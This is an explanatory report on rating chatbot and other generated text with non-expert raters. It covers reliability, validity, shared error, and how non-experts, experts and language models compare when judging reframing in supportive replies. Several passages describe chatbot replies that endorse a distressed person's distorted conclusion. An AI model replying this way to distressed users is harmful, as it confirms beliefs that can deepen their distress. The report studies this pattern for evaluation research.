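# Rating generated text with non-expert raters: guidelines, anchor examples and checks on reliability and validity

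## What a rating study with non-experts involves

In a rating study, people read a set of texts and score them for some quality. Researchers run these studies to compare language models, build datasets, and check the scores that language models assign to texts. They often recruit non-specialists through online work platforms, because specialists are scarcer and cost more. Non-specialists can rate a quality that any reader can judge, such as whether a sentence is easy to follow, with few problems. Rating is harder for them when the study concerns a technique, meaning a specific thing that a writer does in a text and that people usually need training to recognise.

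### The parts of a study

A rating study starts with texts, say 90 chatbot replies, and raters to read them. It has at least one criterion, a single quality that raters score separately from any others. A written guideline explains what each criterion means and how to apply it. Raters record their judgements on a scale, which here is ordinal. Its points, or levels, have an order, but the step from 0 to 1 need not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. The ratings form a grid, with one rating for each combination of text, rater and criterion. Researchers use the grid to draw a conclusion, usually about the system that wrote the texts, for instance that one chatbot uses a particular technique more than another.

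Practice varies a good deal. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) reviewed 89 conference papers from 2018. Where the papers gave figures, the median study had four raters and 100 texts. Fluency was the most common criterion, and 25 criteria appeared only once. Some of these probably overlapped, since the field had no agreed names for the qualities it measured. When a criterion is vague, each rater decides what it means, and these individual interpretations affect the ratings and the study's conclusion.

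### The running example: replies to a person in distress

The rest of this report uses one example, in which a person in distress writes to a chatbot and raters score the chatbot's reply for reframing, from 0 (none) to 3 (the highest level). Reframing means offering a person another way to see their situation. Psychologists often use the term cognitive reappraisal, which *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) defines as changing what a situation means to someone in order to change how it feels.

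Suppose the person writes that a friend has cancelled on them for the third time this month, and concludes that the friend must only ever have been putting up with them. A chatbot could answer, "I'm so sorry. That sounds lonely, and it makes complete sense that you're hurt." This is kind but leaves the person's conclusion unchanged. A second possible reply, "She clearly doesn't value you, and you deserve better," also sounds supportive, but it confirms the conclusion and strengthens it. A third is, "Three cancellations could also mean that she is having a bad month. Did she suggest another day?" Only the third reply reframes the situation, and it is the least warm. An expert, meaning someone with training or professional practice in the technique, would give the other two a 0.

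Published studies make the same distinctions. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, sort supportive behaviour into Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, where Endorse means agreeing with the person's own account of causes or blame. They count reappraisal as present if the reply offers a different explanation, cause or perspective, or invites the person to consider one. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, list ten things people do in empathic messages, and they separate reappraisal from validating feelings and from uplifting statements about the person's strengths. The distinction also matters for treatment, because a chatbot that delivers reappraisal has to help people revise the meanings that keep their distress going, not only listen and validate (*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, 2026).

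Raters can confuse reappraisal with validation partly because the wording can be so similar. Gueorguieva and colleagues give "that was out of your control" as an example of reappraisal and "You're not overreacting" as an example of validation. Both are short and reassuring, but the first changes a belief about what caused the event, while the second confirms a feeling about it. A rater has to be looking for that difference to see it.

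The effects of comforting and reframing replies also overlap. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of people who received AI-written reframes of their own situations, one participant said the reframe had reassured them somewhat. A rater who silently asks "would this make me feel better?" may therefore answer yes to both kinds of reply.

Warmth and reframing often occur together. Chi and colleagues had two language models score 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6, and the Soothe and Reframe scores had a correlation of 0.31 (0 would mean no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). Their Reframe score is broader than reframing as used here, since it also covers general psychological explanation and gentle disagreement about blame. Still, the correlation means that a rater who mistakes warmth for reframing will be right some of the time, which makes the mistake harder to notice. In the same study, the majority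 vote of untrained raters missed a third of the Reframe instances on which both clinically trained raters agreed.

### What a rater may know

Three kinds of knowledge are relevant to rating such a reply, and a person can have one without the others.

Nearly every adult is familiar with the topic here, since most people have been let down by a friend and most have tried to comfort somebody. Knowing the technique means being able to recognise reframing in unfamiliar wording. Chi and colleagues looked for this knowledge in a university's professional counselling programme, where they recruited their two trained raters. Training in the rating task teaches raters to use one particular guideline and scale. It covers matters that no counselling course would, such as where the line between a 1 and a 2 runs, or how to rate a reply that offers a new view in one sentence and withdraws it in the next.

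Raters can be familiar with a kind of message without knowing the technique behind it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, point to earlier experiments in which most people asked to write a comforting message wrote one that was only moderately empathic. They cautiously infer that such people may also fail to recognise someone else's better message. Raters who do know the technique still need to learn the rating task. A counsellor with twenty years of practice may spot every reframe and still place the levels differently from a colleague because neither has read the guideline.

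With training on the task, raters can come close to the judgements of more expert raters on familiar criteria. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favour their own output when they grade texts, an in-house team trained on the guidelines rated qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. A separate team, with more expertise and more training on the guidelines, rated a random 210 of the same items. The two teams' ratings matched 91% of the time on average, and more than 84% of the time on every quality. This is decent evidence that the in-house team had learned the guidelines, but weaker evidence that training would prepare raters to judge techniques, because most readers already have a working idea of helpfulness. The study also can't separate the effects of expertise and training, because the comparison team had more of both.

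A rater is a "non-expert" in relation to a particular criterion. A non-expert rater for reframing has everyday knowledge of distress and support but no training in reframing. A counsellor who is an expert on reframing is a non-expert on whether a reply gives the right dose of a sleeping pill, and the reverse may well be true of a pharmacist. For some criteria, ordinary readers are better judges than experts. Van der Lee and colleagues favour large panels of readers over a few experts, partly because earlier research had found that expert judgements predict readers' reactions only to a limited extent. That advice fits criteria meant to measure readers' reactions, but whether a reply contains an alternative interpretation is a fact about the reply, regardless of how many readers like it.

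A study that uses non-experts to rate reframing assumes that a guideline, some examples and some practice can teach them enough of the technique for this narrow task. That may be true, but the researchers have to test it, and agreement among the raters is not a sufficient test.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent ratings are across raters or occasions. Validity is how well the ratings measure the technique they are meant to measure.

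Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures for computational linguistics, explain that if people working independently produce similar results, we can infer that they understand the guideline similarly and will keep applying it that way. Reliability is a precondition for validity, because if one rater gives a reply 0 and another gives it 3, at least one of them has mismeasured it. But raters who share an understanding of the guideline may still have misunderstood it. Artstein (2012), in lecture slides, compares this to a thermometer that gives consistent readings but may be wrongly calibrated.

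A rater's consistency over time gets less attention than agreement between raters. A rater who scores the same reply 1 on Monday and 3 on Friday is unstable, regardless of how other raters score it. *Consistency is Key*, which includes a systematic review of language-processing research, found that researchers rarely report checking for this.

Agreement can mislead because raters make two kinds of error, and only one causes them to disagree. Random error comes from tiredness, a misread sentence or a slip of the hand. It pushes ratings up as often as down and differs from rater to rater, so it shows up as disagreement. Averaging reduces random error, and if nine raters make independent errors of similar size, the error in their average rating is typically about a third as large as a single rater's. Shared error comes from something the raters have in common, such as the same misreading of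 the guideline. It produces no disagreement, and averaging doesn't reduce it, however many raters there are.

The invented ratings below show an extreme case in which three raters take "reframing" to mean "being supportive" and score warmth instead. The researchers compare the raters' scores with the reference rating, which is an expert rating.

| Reply | Warmth of the reply | Reference rating for reframing | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
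|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: comforts at length, offers no other view | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B: sets out another explanation, in a flat tone | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: kind, with a passing hint at another view | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D: brisk, with one specific alternative | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The raters agree with one another on every reply, but all their ratings are wrong, and their ranking is the exact reverse of the expert's. Comparing averages doesn't reveal the error, since the raters' mean and the expert's mean are both 1.5. It can be found only by comparing the raters' scores with the expert's for each reply.

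Researchers usually summarise agreement with a coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The three raters in the table would have a coefficient of 1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of such measures, treats high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines, and low agreement as a possible sign of vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy, so it is useful to distinguish them. Even when agreement is high, a clear guideline may have led every rater to judge the wrong quality.

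Shared error also occurs outside invented tables. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared labels from language models with labels that people had assigned by hand. On roughly a fifth of the texts, easy ones, the models consistently agreed. On the rest they agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and by more than random deviations would explain. A researcher who looked only at agreement among the models would have found it reassuring. (The human labels may contain mistakes of their own, so the result shows that the models depart from them in a common direction, and leaves open who is right in any single case.)

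With real replies, the errors would be less regular than in the table and probably harder to catch, because warmth and reframing are partly correlated. They could still reverse a conclusion. When Chi and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 to answer as a close friend, its replies scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on Soothe than its default replies and 0.08 lower on Reframe. If raters mistook warmth for reframing, their ratings would suggest that the instruction increases reframing, when it slightly reduces it.

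### What published studies disclose about their raters

To judge whether something like this happened in a published study, a reader needs to know who the raters were, what they read beforehand and how they practised. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how generated text is evaluated, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) concluded that human evaluations rarely produce replicable results because they are insufficiently documented. A later audit quantified the gaps in documentation.

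Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined papers from the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2018 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation", and found 1,995 candidates. They kept the 1,603 that described human annotation they could analyse. Their unit of analysis was the annotation task, in which people follow the same instructions on the same data. The papers contained 2,667 such tasks.

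The audit was also a kind of rating study, with papers as the texts. Twelve researchers first coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand in 26 categories, with at least two people on each paper, and resolved their disagreements. The team then tested six language models against the agreed labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average agreement coefficient of 0.61, compared with 0.59 between the human coders before they discussed their disagreements. The team then used it to code the full set.

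| Detail reported | All tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Training of raters | 18.7% | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Guidelines, complete enough to reuse | 34.1% | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| A named agreement measure | 39.8% | 34.5% | 42.0% |

The last row is based on the audit's counts, in which 1,605 of the 2,667 tasks have no named agreement measure. Agreement does not apply to some of those tasks because they had a single rater or involved free writing, so among the tasks that could have reported a measure, more than 40% did.

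The expertise figure looks much better than the others, but it is the least trustworthy. It includes 1,061 tasks, about 40% of the total, that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. Only about 47% of tasks came with a stated level of expertise. The category was also hard to code, because the human coders agreed on only 52% of tasks and the model matched the final label on 53%. The "no special knowledge" class is a problem for a study of reframing, because anyone who mistakes reframing for ordinary kindness would put the study there.

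The training figure is more reliable, with 83% agreement between the human coders and an 87.5% match for the model. The coders counted trial rounds, calibration sessions and even earlier experience with the annotation software as training, yet fewer than one task in five qualified. Raters may have been trained even if a paper doesn't mention it, but without that information a reader who finds a coefficient of 0.8 can't tell whether the raters agreed about reframing or about warmth.

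Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their search terms may favour papers that feature human annotation prominently, so the true rates across the field could be lower. Reporting has improved since 2018. Of the four details in the table, reporting of guidelines rose the most. Reporting of whether raters were paid, which is not in the table, rose even more, from 37.5% of tasks in the earlier period to 63.3% in the later one. But throughout the period, papers gave less detail about tasks in which people judged model output than about tasks in which people built datasets. The missing details included recruitment, pay, training and quality control.

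## What non-experts notice and miss, compared with experts and language models

The most direct way to learn what non-expert raters miss is to have experts rate the same texts and compare the ratings. Several teams have done this, and some also included language models as raters. The texts range from supportive conversations to science-fiction haiku, and the experts from clinically trained raters to published poets, so the exact figures are unlikely to carry over to a new study. The kinds of criteria that non-experts find difficult are more consistent across studies.

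### Twenty-one criteria for supportive conversations

Kumar and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They took 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another responds, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own criteria for empathic communication, 21 in all. Three of the paper's authors served as experts: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings. Three datasets already had non-expert ratings, from people the original researchers had hired through online platforms. For the fourth, Kumar and colleagues recruited 150 people. They also ran three language models and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from early 2025, for the main comparison.

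They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a coefficient for two raters that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The first column of figures below gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The second compares the experts' median rating with the non-experts' rating (averaged where there were several), and the third compares it with Gemini's.

| Criterion | Between experts | Experts and non-experts | Experts and Gemini |
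|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Is relevant to the conversation | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Encourages the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Communicates an understanding of experiences and feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
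| Is easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Gives practical support, such as advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Shows effort in the writing | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Gives emotional support | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen (six criteria) | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.63 |
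| Demonstrates an understanding of feelings | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Median agreement is 0.33 between experts and non-experts, compared with 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. The paper's discussion gives the first figure as 0.20, but its results give 0.33, which matches the median calculated from the figures for the individual criteria.

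Non-experts did best on qualities that most readers can judge. On warmth, relevance and ease of understanding, they agreed with the experts' median rating more closely than the experts agreed with one another, and more closely than Gemini did. (The median of three experts is steadier than any one of them, which makes it easier to agree with. Each figure also rests on only 50 conversations, so narrow differences may be due to chance.)

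The result on warmth complicates a study of reframing, because raters who are unsure what reframing means may instead rate warmth, which they can judge fairly reliably.

### Visible acts and judgements that need inference

Some criteria concern acts that are easy to see in the text. Asking someone to say more usually involves a question, and giving advice usually involves a suggestion. The experts agreed well with each other on these criteria. Non-experts agreed with the experts more on the criteria involving questions than on most others, with agreement of 0.51 for exploring the person's feelings and 0.43 for encouraging them to elaborate.

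Their two lowest results were for paraphrasing and dismissing emotions. A rater has to compare a reply with what the person said earlier to recognise a paraphrase, and recognising dismissal means working out what a reply implies about feelings it may never mention. In one conversation, the supporter answered, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One non-expert agreed, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions, a third that it encouraged elaboration, and a fourth that it demonstrated understanding.

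In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one non-expert saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Some conversations had as many as 11 non-expert raters, which made such disagreement more likely, but the median was three, the same as the number of experts.

The distinction between visible and inferred qualities is only part of the explanation. Across all 21 criteria, the experts' agreement with one another correlated only weakly (0.17) with their agreement with non-experts. This is partly because of the six criteria about how a reply would make someone feel, on which the experts agreed with one another but not with non-experts. The experts' agreement on those six is less impressive than it looks, because their ratings overlapped so heavily across the criteria that they may have been making one overall judgement several times.

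Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar but looser pattern in political texts. The three, all PhD students, took one yes-or-no judgement from each of 14 published political science papers, such as whether a text concerned taxes, and labelled 100 texts for each judgement without discussing them. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that works for any number of raters, was 0.75 for taxes and 0.73 for fiscal policy, where the vocabulary often indicates the answer, and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. But the highest figure, 0.87, was for negative campaigning, which keywords alone probably could not identify. Rare labels also complicate the comparison, because they can lower alpha even when raters nearly always agree. For commercial issues, alpha was only 0.37, although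 the students gave the same label 90% of the time.

How much a rater has to infer depends partly on the guideline. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote their guideline for one of the harder judgements, about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

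Some of that gain may have come from the raters having written the new rules themselves or seen the texts before. Neither explanation applies to the language models, yet most of the recent ones also moved closer to the students, with several reaching between 0.54 and 0.64. The clearer rules therefore seem to have helped. Two small, older models did worse with the new guideline, perhaps because it was more complex and they could not follow it.

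Raters can easily spot the wording of a reframe, such as "another way to look at this." To know whether the reply actually reframes, they must first identify what the person believed and then check whether the reply offers something different. In the example of the friend who keeps cancelling, a chatbot could write, "Look at it another way: she was never really your friend." That reply is worded as a reframe but repeats the person's own conclusion.

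### Generous scores

Non-experts can also notice a behaviour but misjudge its strength. In one conversation that Kumar and colleagues describe, the supporter asks, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts and the non-expert all counted this as exploring the person's situation. The experts rated it weak because it is superficial and sends the person elsewhere for support, while the non-expert gave it the highest possible score.

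Non-experts gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 criteria. In one dataset, non-experts found strong communication of understanding in half of the conversations, while experts found it in a fifth. Kumar and colleagues suggest that non-experts give supporters credit for meaning well. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they say the two groups may also have put in different amounts of effort.

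Whether raters' generosity changes a study's conclusion depends on what prompts it. Adding half a point to every reply leaves the comparison between two chatbots unchanged. But if raters add more to replies that seem well meant, they favour the chatbot that sounds kinder, and the wrong system could score higher in a study of reframing.

### Missed reframing and missed endorsement

In the study closest to the running example, Chi and colleagues tested non-experts on replies by GPT-5.6. They recruited 94 US adults online and showed each one post by a person seeking help, with three replies. The model had written one reply without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The raters did not know this, or that the replies came from a language model. They judged whether each of nine behaviours was present and then how strong it was. The researchers grouped the behaviours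 into Soothe, Reframe and Endorse (agreement with the person's own account).

About three non-experts rated each of 90 replies, and two clinically trained raters independently rated 60 of them. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cases both trained raters marked present that a majority of non-experts also marked present. Specificity is the same measure for cases marked absent. The intraclass correlation (ICC) here is the share of the variation in a single non-expert's ratings that comes from real differences between texts.

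| Measure | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, single non-expert | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity of the non-expert majority | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Specificity of the non-expert majority | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Weighted kappa between the two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa, non-expert average and trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Non-experts caught most of the soothing, but they also reported it in 41% of the cases where both trained raters found none. With reframing and endorsement, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more. They may have read a kind tone as comfort and paid less attention to what the reply claimed about the situation.

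Endorsement is easy to overlook because it can sound like ordinary loyalty. Under the trained raters' guideline, one form of endorsement is stating another person's motives as fact, as in "They clearly don't respect you." A reader who already sympathises with the writer may accept this without noticing that neither the writer nor the chatbot can know it. Heated language also seldom revealed endorsement in this study's replies. The model endorsed people's interpretations more often when it wrote as a friend than when it wrote as a therapist, but it was not reliably more likely to raise the emotional temperature.

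The 60% figure is imprecise, because it comes from 18 detections in 30 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%. The trained raters agreed on those 30 cases, so they were probably among the clearer ones, which makes it hard to dismiss the misses as borderline calls. But the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement in other cases. Their kappa was only 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The non-experts' average agreed with the trained raters' average about as well, at 0.41. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that non-experts miss endorsement, but poor evidence that trained raters identify it consistently.

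The contrast is better supported for reframing, because the trained raters' agreement was 0.69. But the study's Reframe category includes more than reframing, so the 67% is not a detection rate for reframing alone.

The non-experts did notice differences in how the replies sounded. In 48% of cases, they correctly identified whether the model had been writing as a friend, as a therapist or without a role. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time, and they did better mostly because they recognised the therapist's manner.

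### Larger panels and short training

If one non-expert is unreliable, a researcher might hire many. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked 10 published poets and 106 university students to rate the creativity of 205 short science-fiction poems from 1 to 6. The raters were given no definition of creativity and used their own sense of it, so the study tested untutored judgement.

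The panel of a hundred students was very consistent. On coefficient alpha, which measures how stable a panel's combined rating is and reaches 1 when it is perfectly stable, the students scored 0.94 and the poets 0.83. The students scored higher because their panel was larger. When Kaufman and colleagues adjusted both figures to panels of 10, the students fell to 0.58 and the poets stayed at 0.80. The students' ratings were also a poor guide to the poets' ratings. The two panels' averages had a correlation of only 0.22, which means that they shared less than 5% of their variation.

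Averaging had removed much of the random error and left whatever standard the students shared. They were also more generous, with an average of 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. (The size of that gap is doubtful, since the highest student rating in the paper is 6.88, above the top of the scale.)

Non-experts also differ from one another. Kaufman and colleagues cite one earlier study in which gifted high school students with a strong interest in creative writing agreed with one another and significantly with experts, and another in which theatre enthusiasts fell between novices and experts. Someone who reads about psychology for pleasure may likewise rate text differently from someone who has never heard of reframing. Kaufman and colleagues thought basic training might bring novices' ratings closer to those of experts, but they didn't test this.

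Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training nor averaging closes the gap between non-experts and experts. In EPITOME, one of their four datasets, the non-experts had received up to an hour of training. Kumar and colleagues cite the criterion of exploring the person's feelings, on which these non-experts reached 0.51 and the experts 0.76.

On the other two EPITOME criteria, warmth and communicating understanding, the same non-experts agreed with the experts' median rating at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. On understanding, their weakness was in judging degree, as they found strong examples in half of the conversations. No untrained group rated these conversations, so the effect of the hour of training is unknown. The results show that an hour of training did not turn non-experts into experts on every criterion, but they do not show that training fails.

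In the dataset for which Kumar and colleagues recruited their own raters, non-experts' ratings, even when averaged, agreed with the experts' ratings less well than the experts agreed with one another. A typical conversation had three non-expert raters.

### When trained readers changed their verdict

Experts may also rely on surface features, and their advantage can shrink when those features disappear. Two studies of literary prose show this. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading graduate programmes in creative writing and several language models imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The judges chose either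 the better written passage or, with the author's original beside them, the closer imitation of its style.

In the first condition, the models worked from a prompt with 20 sample excerpts. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage, and one below 1 means that they favoured the human passage.

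| Question and condition | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted model | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Closer in style, prompted model | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned model | 8.16 | 16.65 |

With the prompted models, trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for writing quality, while general readers preferred the AI passages. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin. General readers also agreed little with one another about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after. The trained writers' kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.67.

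Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for the cause in the stylistic habits that make AI prose recognisable. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted condition, the more detectable a passage was, the less the trained writers liked it. General readers were much less sensitive to detectability. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and the trained writers' preferences. After fine-tuning, it accounted for about 1%, not distinguishable from zero. So clichés were part of what the trained writers noticed, but most of the link remains unexplained.

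In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the preferences of 28 trained writers and 131 general readers between human and model passages, taking each group's majority choice for each pair. The trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models worked from prompts and in 37.8% after fine-tuning. The general readers preferred it in 44.0% and 31.1%, respectively.

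General readers praised passages for flowing well and being easy to follow. They tended to say when a passage moved them without explaining how it did so. The trained writers gave longer reasons, and more often quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's voice or what an image contributed. One general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably long. Wallace is known for long sentences, so the reader had noticed the relevant feature but counted it as a fault.

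Trained readers can slip into the same habits. In an interview with Chakrabarty and Dhillon after the study, one of the writers reported "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more original one.

The fine-tuned passages may have been better, so the result doesn't show that the experts were fooled. The gap between trained and general readers depended on which model wrote the text, and the prompted models here date from 2024, so older comparisons may not apply to reframing by newer models. If experts recognise a chatbot's reframes partly by its stock phrases, a new version with more varied wording could change how well experts and non-experts agree, even if it reframes just as much.

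### Where ordinary readers are the right judges

Disagreement with experts is an error only if the study is meant to measure expert judgment. Kaufman and colleagues compare expert awards with awards decided by the public. A film studio that wants to predict ticket sales may learn more from the public's choice. The students whose ratings could not replace the poets' might be good judges of which poems other students would enjoy. Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise treat general readers as more representative of book buyers than trained writers are.

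For supportive messages, the best evidence comes from the people who received them. In one dataset that Kumar and colleagues used, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel, on six of the criteria. Non-experts agreed with these recipients more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 for non-experts and 0.11 for experts.

Part of this may result from generous scoring. The recipients mostly used the top three points of a seven-point scale, and non-experts also scored high. Weighted kappa penalises differences in level, so two generous groups can agree better than a generous group and a strict one even if neither knows which replies worked best. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility. A correlation, which ignores differences in average level, would help show whether the groups agreed on which replies were better. Even so, 0.33 is low. A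 researcher who wants to know how recipients felt should ask them, and use other non-experts only when that is impossible.

A favourable reaction also doesn't show which techniques a reply used. Chi and colleagues asked their non-experts to rate how helpful each reply was on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the default replies, 2.87 for those written as a friend and 2.78 for those written as a therapist. The friend and therapist averages were close enough to count as equivalent under a limit the researchers had set in advance. Yet across the study's full set of replies, writing as a therapist had raised reframing and lowered endorsement, and writing as a friend had done the opposite. The ratings may measure perceived helpfulness well, but a researcher could not have used them to tell which replies reframed more.

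### Language models in place of experts

In most of these comparisons, a language model came closer to the experts than non-experts did. Gemini was closer on 18 of the 21 criteria for supportive conversations. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two newer models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the trained raters' average on Reframe at 0.71 and 0.65. The non-experts' average agreed with it at 0.51, and the two trained raters agreed with each other at 0.69.

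However, the models often had better instructions than the non-experts. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini an expert-informed account of empathic communication and, for each dataset, three examples with expert scores. Most of the non-expert ratings came from earlier projects, which had their own guidance. Some of the model's lead may therefore come from the prompt, and non-experts with equally good materials might have narrowed the gap.

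Nakamura and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same guidelines to 13 language models and 165 people recruited online. On the seven judgements that the PhD students found easier, the students' average agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder ones, the students' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The online participants agreed with the students less than the models did on both sets, but they were doing a short paid task and may have read the detailed guidelines quickly.

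These results support using a model instead of non-experts when a criterion concerns something in the text and experts can agree about it. Across the 21 criteria, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts when the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67). When experts disagree, there is no settled judgement for a model to reproduce, and the criterion or its guideline needs revising first. The results don't support preferring the model for relevance, warmth or ease of understanding.

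A model's agreement with experts on one criterion also doesn't reliably predict its agreement on another. On the same 50 conversations, Gemini agreed with the experts at 0.86 on encouraging elaboration and at 0.17 on dismissing emotions. A researcher who wants a model to rate reframing therefore has to compare its reframing ratings with those of experts.

Agreement between several models can't replace that comparison, because the models may all be responding to the same surface cues, such as consoling words. However, on the easier judgements, the 13 models Nakamura and colleagues tested tended to disagree on the same texts as the students, which would be surprising if the models relied on cues that people ignore. On a scale from 0 (all models gave the same label) to 0.5 (an even split), the models' average disagreement was 0.08 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.25 for texts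 on which the students disagreed. The models may still share surface cues, since a text full of tax vocabulary is easy for both people and models to label.

The study by Chi and colleagues points the other way. Qwen and Claude agreed more with each other (0.75 to 0.78 across the three behaviours) than with the trained raters' average (0.63 to 0.72). On Endorse, inconsistency among the trained raters could explain the difference. That explanation is less likely on Soothe, where the trained raters agreed with each other at 0.80 and the models at 0.76, but agreement with the trained raters was only 0.67 for Qwen and 0.72 for Claude. Each group may have shared a slightly different idea of soothing. With about 60 replies, the differences may be due to chance, but they fit Chi and colleagues' concern that models used as raters may share blind spots with the models that wrote the text.

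Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with one another on every criterion, with alphas of at least 0.51. The models differed from experts most clearly on dismissing emotions. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.49, but none of the three models exceeded 0.17 with the experts under any prompt the researchers tried. Consoling language may have misled the models, or their shared prompts may have steered them towards the same reading. Newer models may do better.

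To test whether models' reframing scores follow the warmth of a reply, a researcher could mix in some replies that separate tone from technique, like A and B in the invented table earlier, and see which kind the models score higher.

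## Writing guidelines for raters who do not know the technique

When a guideline is vague, experts can fall back on their training, but non-experts have to guess, and they may all make the same wrong guess. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, clearer definitions and rules more than doubled the students' agreement on one difficult judgement. But many published guidelines would leave newcomers to a technique guessing.

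### Flaws in published guidelines

Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, examined human evaluation guidelines in papers from three major language-processing conferences. A keyword search of 3,233 papers from 2020 to 2022 found 677 that involved human evaluation. A second search, for words such as "instruction" and "questionnaire", left 319 that might contain a guideline. They checked those 319 by hand, kept the ones on text generation and extracted 227 guidelines from 202 papers.

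Four college students then looked for flaws in the guidelines, after a training session and a qualifying test. Two students read each guideline, and a third settled any disagreements. The pairs agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.72). The students found at least one flaw in 77% of the guidelines. The table lists the eight kinds of flaw, with an invented example of each from a study of reframing.

| Flaw | Problem | Example |
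|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | Raters can read the task in several ways | "Judge how the reply handles the person's thoughts" |
| Unclear rating | The criterion or the scale points lack a definition | "Score reframing from 0 to 3" |
| Prior knowledge | Raters need background they may not have | "Look for cognitive reappraisal" |
| Edge cases | There is no rule for unusual cases | No rule for a reply that offers a new view and then withdraws it |
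| Unconscious bias | The wording favours one result | "Reply B comes from our improved chatbot" |
| Inflexible instructions | The procedure is needlessly complex or rigid | "Score each sentence, then average the scores" |
| Ethical issues | The researchers overlook matters such as privacy | Real messages with the names left in |
| Others | Anything else | The text breaks off halfway |

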